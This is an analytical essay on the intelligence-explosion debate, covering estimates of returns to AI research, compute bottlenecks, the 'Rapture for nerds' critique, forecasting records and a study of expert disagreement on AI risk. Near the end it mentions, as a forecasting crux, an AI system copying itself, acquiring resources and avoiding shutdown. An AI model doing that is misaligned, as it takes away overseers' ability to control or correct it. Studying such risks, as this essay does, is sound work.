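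So as general models improve, they also get better at one job that helps to train models. Walsh saw no reason to expect this in 2016, when each leading system did only one thing and a speech recogniser, for example, couldn't write a program. A narrower version of his objection still holds, because making a learning algorithm run faster is easier than discovering a better one.

Chalmers's argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that the small gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries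 may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

In a more recent test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch AI's own tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's general score may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would contribute to research.

More researchers, or faster ones, may not make up for a lack of quality. Walsh wrote that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody can know without running the experiment on an accurately simulated dog. Tadepalli raises the same problem with standard economic models of research. Because these models add up everyone's contributions, they imply that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first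 GPT models.

### Fishing for ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would fare no better, because good ideas become scarcer no matter who is looking for them.

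Walsh gives an example of how this could stop a runaway. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence can never more than double. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. But that series grows so slowly that, at one generation a month, it would take about a thousand years for the total to reach ten times the first gain. The example shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but it offers little support for an explosion.

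It is therefore not enough to show that ideas get harder to find. The question is whether they get harder faster than the number of researchers grows, when the researchers are themselves a product of the research. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answered it in terms of a single number, in a study for the research organisation Forethought:

returns = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

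Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company can get from the same computers. If the returns are above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, which more than pays for the next doubling of effort. If they are below 1, the supply falls behind. (Eth and Davidson call this number r, but it is different from the exponent r in Ord's equation. The exponent equals 2 minus 1 divided by the returns, so both numbers have their threshold at 1.)

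In Thorstad's semiconductor example, Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. By this measure, the returns were about 5, far above the threshold, even though each doubling under Moore's law took more and more research. Chips couldn't do the research, so no explosion followed. Steeply diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a runaway, at least until progress reaches a physical limit. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

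His better argument, made elsewhere in the paper, is that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If research ability behaves the same way, doubling the number of transistors doesn't double research ability, and returns measured in transistors mean little. Estimates of the returns to AI software partly avoid this problem, because greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of the same AI, but they still assume that twice as many copies can do twice as much research.

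### Slightly above or slightly below one

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. With returns of 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last, so at twice the speed it takes 11 percent less time. With returns of 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 19 percent longer.

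| Returns | Time for the first ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1,800 years | millions of years |
| 0.8 | 12 years | 70 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 2.52 | 17 months | 8 days |

The calculation assumes that the returns never change and that companies can use each improvement immediately, without waiting for a new training run. Both assumptions make progress in the rows above 1 look faster than it would be.

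The values 0.45 and 2.52 are the ends of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval, so his estimate is consistent with a thousandfold gain taking anywhere from a year and a half to more than 1,500 years. He got his central value, 1.07, by combining two growth rates. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the two have doubled at nearly the same pace.

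Other researchers made the same kind of estimate for different fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought, studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in work from 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates for Epoch AI. Tadepalli collected all of these estimates.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
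| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which supports Good's mechanism more than sceptics would have predicted. But four of the six ranges include 1, and a fifth starts at 1. The estimates also share assumptions and draw on some of the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Ho and Whitfill concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

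Efficiency is the main source of the uncertainty. One study that Tadepalli uses found that better algorithms had cut the cost of reaching a given score on a graduate-level science test 3.2-fold a year. That figure alone would put the returns at about 1.4. Another study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit grows with model size and a factor of only 2.6 to everything else. If only the 2.6-fold gain counted, the returns would be about 0.1.

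Tadepalli also simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and 49 percent of them led to an explosion, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other values in his model combined. Researchers can measure that rate today, without waiting for AI to automate anything.

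### More researchers with the same computers

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require computing power. A million AI researchers might not have enough of it to test their ideas. Tadepalli's estimate leaves out this limit because his model includes only the computing power that runs the researchers themselves.

Epoch AI made this objection to the Forethought work. If experiments and ideas each need the other, it wrote, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Davidson took up the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using the elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus applied to the whole economy. Here it measures how readily extra research labour can replace computing power. If the two inputs start with equal weight and the elasticity, σ, is below 1, then even an unlimited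 supply of superintelligent researchers can speed up progress by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up with the same computers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's example used the value that gives a limit of about 30. That limit would rule out a runaway on existing computers, because research would stop speeding up while ideas kept getting harder to find. It would still allow roughly thirty years of software progress in the first year. A limit of 2 would hardly be noticeable compared with the changes AI has already gone through.

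Critics of this argument replied that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of the field. If the elasticity had been well below 1 throughout, they argued, one of the two would have become a hard limit by now, and neither has. Davidson found this fairly persuasive against the simple formula, but less so if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. As those models grow, each of these experiments takes more computing power, so a company can own far more computers than before and still be unable to run more experiments.

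The available data aren't enough to show which of these pictures is right. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending and staffing of leading AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace computing power when they counted raw computing power, but could hardly replace it at all when they counted experiments relative to the size of the leading models.

Research on algorithms favours the pessimistic view. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work at the University of Chicago which found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. This fits Gundlach's result that most past gains grew with scale. A company with a fixed stock of computers might therefore find only the smaller improvements, however many AI researchers it ran. The optimists' best reply is that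 better researchers waste fewer experiments. They may choose tests more carefully, stop bad runs sooner or use small models to predict how large ones will behave. How far they can take this is unknown, because nobody has tried it with researchers much better than the best humans.

Companies can buy more computers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A feedback loop that would die out on existing computers could continue as companies bought more. Its pace would then depend on chip factories and power stations, and on investors' willingness to pay for them.

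This growth also makes it hard to tell from the historical evidence what sped up progress, because computing power, staff and AI assistance have all increased together. To separate their effects, a laboratory could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and different numbers of AI agents, set them all the same research goal, and see which shortage slows progress more.

### What would count against the mechanism

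Jack Clark wrote in June that AI systems could become able to build their own successors "in the near future", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). He gave no date and used the word "could", so nothing that happens will contradict his claim, but its premises are easier to test.

If new models kept raising their general scores but stopped improving on fixed research tasks, such as Anthropic's speed-up test, that would be evidence against the claim that better AI does better research. The task would need room for improvement, since a program that already runs as fast as possible can't show a gain. If the human share of the work stayed at 20 percent for several years while models improved at everything else, that would count against the claim that AI can take over the research. It would also limit the speed-up to fivefold, by Thorstad's arithmetic.

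The returns are harder to test, because the difference between success and failure is small at first. In the calculation above, the first three doublings take 16 months with returns of 1.2 and 22 months with returns of 0.8. The third takes a little under five months with the higher returns and eight and a half with the lower. A company that had automated nearly all its research could see this difference in its own records within two years, if it allowed for the computers it had added. If the doublings took longer and longer, that would be strong evidence against a software explosion. Shorter and shorter doublings would be evidence for one over the range observed, but Ord showed that such evidence can't establish that the pattern will continue.

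Any such test also needs an agreed threshold for how much automation is enough, and Favaro and Phillie Wright have proposed a measure that could supply it. According to Tadepalli, they divided Anthropic's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic has published only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check the result or find out whether the tasks not yet automated are the difficult ones.

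*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a broader set of measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to computing instead of people. Only the companies have these figures. They are also the only ones who know how much computing power goes to experiments, how much efficiency each new model gains, and how many promising ideas are untested for lack of computing power.

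METR got closer to this information than any other outsider has reported getting when it assessed how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research by October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR's estimate was subjective and covered only one company. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that this leaves the public relying on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

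## What the "Rapture for nerds" comparison shows

Some critics see no need to look at company records or growth data, because they think belief in the singularity is a religion. Their favourite nickname for the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* attributes to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Shalizi (1999) was already using the phrase as another name for the singularity in a book review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

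The Rapture is a doctrine popular among American evangelicals. An essay in boundary 2 online describes it as a New Testament prophecy that believers in Christ will go to heaven together. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, Paul writes that the Christian dead will rise first, and that living believers will then join them in the clouds. In the version that the preacher John Nelson Darby spread from the 1830s, everyone else stays behind and suffers years of disaster. Many churches don't teach this. MacLeod's joke is that people who would laugh at the doctrine have made their own version, in which computers raise people up.

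In the novel, however, the nerds were right, as Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, reminded people who quote the line. They had their Rapture, and they were conscious afterwards, "not zombie programs". The first of these post-humans went mad, and Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, describes how the Cassini Division, the military force that gives the novel its title, plans a pre-emptive strike on the ones who remain. The economist Robin Hanson, who takes the singularity seriously, enjoyed the book, although he told a futurists' mailing list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" (Hanson, 2000, *MacLeod's Cassini Division*).

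The science-fiction writers Doctorow and Stross adapted the phrase for the title of their 2012 comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In the novel, only a billion people are left on Earth, and the rest have moved into a computer built from dismantled moons and planets. The hero, a Welsh technophobe, testifies before a tribunal deciding whether to wipe out everyone who still has a body. The review in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls MacLeod's phrase "dismissive and ironic" and finds the same irony here, but in this story too the transformation has really happened. Neither novel was a forecast. Doctorow wrote in an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website that his singularity stories have the same relation to futurism as romance novels have to love.

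Stross later dropped the irony. In a talk, *dude you broke the future* (2018), he said that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", and gave up the singularity as a way of explaining the world. He also saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming. He expected tools that would be no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. (A Boeing 737 does fly faster than a seagull, so a believer need not object to the comparison.)

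### The joke as an argument

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Belief in the singularity resembles belief in the end times. Both hold that the great event is near, that it will lift people out of their present condition and abolish death, and that it will save a particular group.
2. People hold end-times beliefs without evidence, and keep them when the predicted dates pass.
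3. So the singularity deserves no credence.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that whatever resembles end-times belief in these ways shares its faults. But the stated premises are worth checking first.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed case for the resemblance. In an introduction to later work, Geraci and Robinson summarise his argument that the popular science books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In those texts, good and evil divide the world, and God will soon end the conflict by creating a new world and giving people purified bodies. Geraci finds the same plot in Moravec and Kurzweil, with machines and biology in place of good and evil. In their books, minds are stuck in bodies that forget, age and die, until computers create a better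 world, which people enter as software.

Geraci also argues, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and notes that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces them to an older desire, found in many cultures, to transform human life radically. He argues that before the Enlightenment people could express this desire only through religion and magic. If Hughes is right, Christianity may explain the form of Kurzweil's story better than it explains the desire behind it.

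The resemblance is much closer for some versions of the singularity than for others.

| | The Rapture | Kurzweil and Moravec | Good's intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Soon | This century | Whenever machines become better than people at designing machines |
| Who brings it about | God | People and their machines | Machines that design machines |
| What happens to death | Believers escape it | Uploaded minds need not die | The argument makes no promise |
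| Who is saved | Believers | Anyone who becomes software | Possibly everyone, possibly nobody |

The comparison is weakest on who is saved. The Rapture separates believers from everyone else, whereas a superintelligence that cured all diseases or killed everyone would do so regardless of people's beliefs about it. Sullivan drew a similar distinction among singularities, calling the most extreme one the "Technorapture", in which everyone on Earth uploads within hours and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe. He found it reasonable to reject this scenario, but thought the underlying idea was only that brains and bodies are machines that people can come to understand and improve.

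### Would the copy be you?

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the promise of immortality in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. She calls the outlook of Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler "techno-supernaturalism" and draws some striking parallels with religious writing. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, much as St Anselm wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a post-human joy that people today "cannot fathom", and the medieval rabbi Moses Maimonides said much the same of bliss in the world to come.

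Proudfoot's main objection, which doesn't depend on such parallels, is to Kurzweil's claim that a person is a pattern of information, so that anyone whose pattern continues in a computer survives. Suppose a woman dies and a technician starts two perfect copies of her, one on the internet and one in a robot on a distant planet. She can't be identical to both copies, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are in different places having different experiences. If neither copy is the woman, she has not survived. And if making two copies doesn't save her, it is hard to see why making only one would.

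Upgrades raise a similar problem. Moravec promised uploaded people endless improvement, but a person who is only a pattern would seem to end when the pattern changes. Tipler answered that survival requires only a sufficiently similar pattern. But a long series of small changes can produce something nothing like the original, even though each stage is close to the one before.

Kurzweil conceded that a copy of him made during his lifetime would not be him, even if he then died, but he kept his theory as a "personal philosophy". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to one's understanding. The comparison is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's hopes for himself. Philosophers have proposed solutions to the duplication problem, but a person can live forever as software only if one of them works.

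Good's mechanism does not depend on any of them. Machines could design better machines even if no human ever survived as a program. Proudfoot herself notes that using the singularity as a therapy for the fear of death does not show that the hypothesis is false.

### The charge of fideism

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord tried to show that belief in the Singularity has no evidence behind it. They distinguished three ways of believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen. A rationalist has a deductive argument for it. An empiricist has perceived it directly. A fideist believes without evidence, or even against it, as the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard recommended for Christianity.

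In the full version, written with Paul Bello for the 2012 collection, they applied this scheme to the argument that Chalmers had developed from Good's. They set it out in three premises, leading from human-level AI to AI above the human level and then to superintelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how likely the premises are. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello began by arguing that the first premise is neither certain nor beyond reasonable doubt. Mathematicians have described idealised machines that complete infinitely many steps, and if the brain worked like one of these, no ordinary computer could match it. This is a weak objection, since a forecaster doesn't need certainty. They then asked whether the premises were at least probable. They wrote that in 2012 a sharp toddler could hold a conversation far better than any machine, and that no machine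 could write a program from the mathematical definition of a simple function, as beginners do in introductory courses. They thought this made human-level AI look highly unlikely, though they conceded that "this isn't much of an argument".

Language models now do both. If these failures counted against the first premise in 2012, the successes should count in its favour today. The verdict of fideism therefore depended partly on the state of the technology, and a belief whose support changes as machines change is not held purely on faith.

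Another of their objections has held up better. They searched believers' writings for an account of what superintelligence could do that human intelligence could not, and found none. Neither greater speed alone nor perfect chess would impress them. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence still needs to give critics such an account, for the same reason that a forecast needs a resolution criterion.

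Probable premises also don't guarantee a probable conclusion. Suppose a believer gives each of the three steps a 79 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.79³, or about 49 percent. So a person can find every step plausible and still be overconfident about the whole argument, without relying on faith.

Vinge replied in the same volume that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Because a decisive experiment on future technology is usually impossible, he recommended considering several scenarios and watching for symptoms and benchmarks. He granted that some of the people involved would be "somewhat fideistic" and accepted this, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less. Bringsjord and his co-authors conceded that a belief held on faith can turn out to be true.

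### Missed dates on both sides

Predicted dates for the end times have a poor record. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil's view of the future with the popular Christianity of Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* suggested that the final events could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. They had not come by 1988, and Lindsey kept writing books about the end times.

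AI forecasters have missed dates too. Good's twentieth-century date for an ultraintelligent machine passed without one. He had opened his famous paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that a coordinated effort could produce the singularity by around 2016. Because his forecast depended on that effort, anyone can defend it by saying the effort never happened.

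In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Forecasters most often said it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. One possible explanation is that an event twenty years off is near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will hold the forecaster accountable if it doesn't happen.

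Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed in the early 1990s that several colleagues expected mind uploading to become possible at about the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly later named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. Fear of death may still influence some forecasters, but it doesn't explain the dates they collected.

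If forecasters always say that AI is twenty years away, we learn almost nothing from them about when it will arrive. That is a good reason to distrust the forecasters, but it isn't evidence that AI will never arrive.

Kurzweil's record is easier to grade because he made so many specific predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them, mostly about the world of 2009, and judged 127 (86 percent) entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong then asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they found about as many wrong as right. The two lists differed, but loose wording probably explains much of the gap. For example, Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A lenient grader might count the phones and music players that people carried in 2009, but a strict one would not.

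When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and rated more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil's accuracy therefore fell as he looked further ahead, which is a reason to be cautious about the singularity date he published forty years in advance. Some of the failures look more like delays. For example, he expected people in 2019 to be starting relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, which was premature but describes the chatbots of the 2020s rather well.

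Sceptics have made bad predictions too. The table compares two early forecasts by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and one by Kurzweil with the expectations of four people who doubted what computers could do or how soon they could do it: the chess master David Levy, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, and the economist Frank Levy, who wrote with Richard Murnane.

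| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1985, and cannot yet |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer will beat the world chess champion before 2000 | It did |
| David Levy, 1968 | No program will beat him at chess within ten years | He won the bet in 1978 |
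| Hofstadter, 1979 | Only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess | Deep Blue could do little except play chess |
| Hut, 1997 | A computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016 |
| Frank Levy and Murnane, 2004 | It is hard to imagine rules that would let a computer turn left across traffic | In 2010 Google announced that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads |

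A list like this can't show how often either side is wrong, because people remember the striking failures. Missed dates no more refute the singularity than sceptics' misjudgements about particular tasks refute scepticism. The failures do show that people on both sides have been too sure of their intuitions about what is hard for a machine. David Levy did better partly because he predicted something narrow, with a deadline, in a field he knew extremely well.

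### What happens when prophecy fails

The idea that believers hold their beliefs more firmly after a failed prediction owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. Martin said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. No saucer came, and before dawn she announced a new message, that the group had saved the world by spreading light. According to the book, members who had avoided reporters then telephoned them and began to look for converts.

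Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy could hardly bear to think it was false, and each new convert made it easier to keep believing.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting well before the date. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group soon broke up. The observers had also influenced the group by making up psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the climax. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors had known this.

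If Kelly is right, critics of the singularity should stop citing the case as proof that failure strengthens belief. There is other evidence that belief can survive a failed prediction. Martin kept reporting messages from space for decades under another name. A 1962 study by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described members of a church who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844. When that did not happen, many of them left the movement. A minority decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew from that group.

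Believers in the singularity have not yet seen their deadline pass, as Dorothy Martin's followers had by 22 December 1954, the day after her predicted flood. Vinge's range ends in four years, and Kurzweil's date is nineteen years away. Some individuals have certainly moved their dates, but it matters more whether they also became less confident and whether they ever change their minds in a direction they dislike.

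The writer James Barrat saw Good's unpublished autobiographical notes from 1998. According to Barrat, Good quoted his old line about human survival depending on an ultraintelligent machine and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". Good still thought such machines were coming, but he no longer took comfort in the belief.

### What follows from a resemblance

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the idea, partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis. It did resemble that story, and Lemaître's religion might have made the idea easier for him to entertain, but neither fact had any bearing on whether the universe had a beginning. Astronomers largely settled the matter after 1965, when they detected radiation left over from the universe's hot early stages.

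Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A believer writing as Singularity Utopia (2011) made a similar point in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, arguing that a car is not a cheetah just because both are fast. The logic is sound, but the same post looks forward to living for ever, travelling freely to any planet and making any product at home for nothing, which makes its denial of any likeness to religion less convincing.

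Motives matter when a person's judgement is the only evidence. If a researcher says that AI will arrive in twenty years because that feels about right, it is relevant that the researcher is afraid of dying or is raising money. If the researcher offers an argument with checkable premises, others should check them, and the motive matters much less. The same applies to sceptics, who may take comfort in thinking that machines will never replace them or that nothing terrible will happen.

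Supporters also reply that they have a mechanism, whereas the Rapture requires a miracle. This reply works well for Good's version, because economists can estimate how much research it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, and the result could count against the prediction. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the Second Coming. The reply is weaker for uploading. Proudfoot points out that supporters of uploading rarely explain whether a computer would have to copy individual molecules, neurons or only larger groups of neurons. If all they can say is that it must copy whatever is needed for consciousness, they have not yet described a mechanism. The reply is weaker still for Moravec's and Tipler's suggestion that future machines will bring back the dead by simulating them. The surviving traces of the past would fit many different histories, and nobody has explained how the machines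 would pick the right one or why they would try.

The word "Rapture" also fits people who expect salvation better than it fits people who expect a catastrophe. Religious apocalypses include disasters, but they usually spare the faithful. Eden separates a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which writers often describe as a disaster, from one in which people enhance themselves and overcome disease and ageing. He complains that dismissing the singularity as the "Rapture of the Nerds" makes the whole debate about the risks of AI look illegitimate.

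### Which past cases should count?

The joke can also be a rough statistical argument. Many people have predicted the end of the world as we know it, and all of them have been wrong, so the next prediction will probably be wrong too. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If a hundred such predictions have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of being right, or about 1 percent.

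Judging the singularity by how similar predictions turned out is a legitimate way to start a forecast, but the result depends on which predictions count as similar. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, also finds a similar story in classical Marxism, in which history heads for a final utopia. A critic could therefore group the singularity with failed political prophecies, while a believer could group it with inventions that experts had called impossible, such as the aeroplane. The believer would get a much more favourable result, because people mostly remember the "impossible" inventions that worked.

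People who agree on the class can still disagree about how to measure the time between the events in it. Farming and industry each changed human life profoundly and raised the growth rate of the world economy. Two such breaks in roughly 10,000 years suggest a chance of about 2 percent per century. In a study published in 2000, Hanson measured the time between breaks in doublings of the economy instead of years. The economy now doubles far more often than it did in the age of farming, so by this measure the same history suggested that another break could well come within a century.

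Neither way of counting is obviously right, and two breaks are too few to decide between them. A good reference class contains cases that succeeded or failed for reasons that also apply to the new case. End-times dates failed because the people who set them relied on revelation or on numbers in scripture, which are not evidence about future events. A singularity date belongs in that class if its basis is no better, for example if it relies on a guru's confidence or on a curve chosen because it ends in the desired year. An argument about measured returns to research is more like other technology forecasts, which also fail often but usually for different reasons.

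The comparison therefore supports a warning about bias. People could easily be too quick to believe an idea that promises an end to death, gives its followers a special role in history and always seems about twenty years away, so they should demand better evidence for it than for a dull idea. That applies most of all to the promise of immortality and to dates that rest on personal judgement. But the warning is not evidence about how likely an intelligence explosion is. A critic who thinks the chance is negligible still has to show which step in Good's argument fails.

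## Why informed people still disagree

People on each side of this dispute often suspect that the other side hasn't understood the arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed, but their views remained almost as far apart as when they began.

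Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A singularity could happen without such a catastrophe, but the participants also gave their views on several steps towards a singularity.

### Eight weeks of argument

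*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk with eleven who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so little of their disagreement comes from not knowing those arguments.

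The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sample was only 22 people, and the institute chose people who disagreed, so the initial gap can't show how much experts in general disagree. But that selection doesn't explain why the participants barely changed their forecasts.

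| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outdo people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force that determines the future? | 2450 | 2045 |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years? | 30% | 40% |

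The second question is the closest to asking about the singularity, and the two groups' answers are 405 years apart. Yet both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work within the century. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to change the world that much, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for others, as the arrival of humans did for the large mammals of most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted a demonstration.

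### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, because it would demonstrate something they had doubted. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for several more years without that danger appearing.

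The forecasts of a typical pair, one forecaster from each group, differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to the METR question should narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, averaged over the possible answers, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

Individuals could hope to learn more than this. At least half of the people in each group had a question about as useful as the one in this example. A participant gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to the question will be yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. But the two groups' best questions were different. The concerned group's were mostly about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one group's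 question might therefore not change the other group's forecasts. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public argument, were of little use to either group.

One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think relying on peers in this way is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. It can also delay everyone's change of mind if each person waits for the others.

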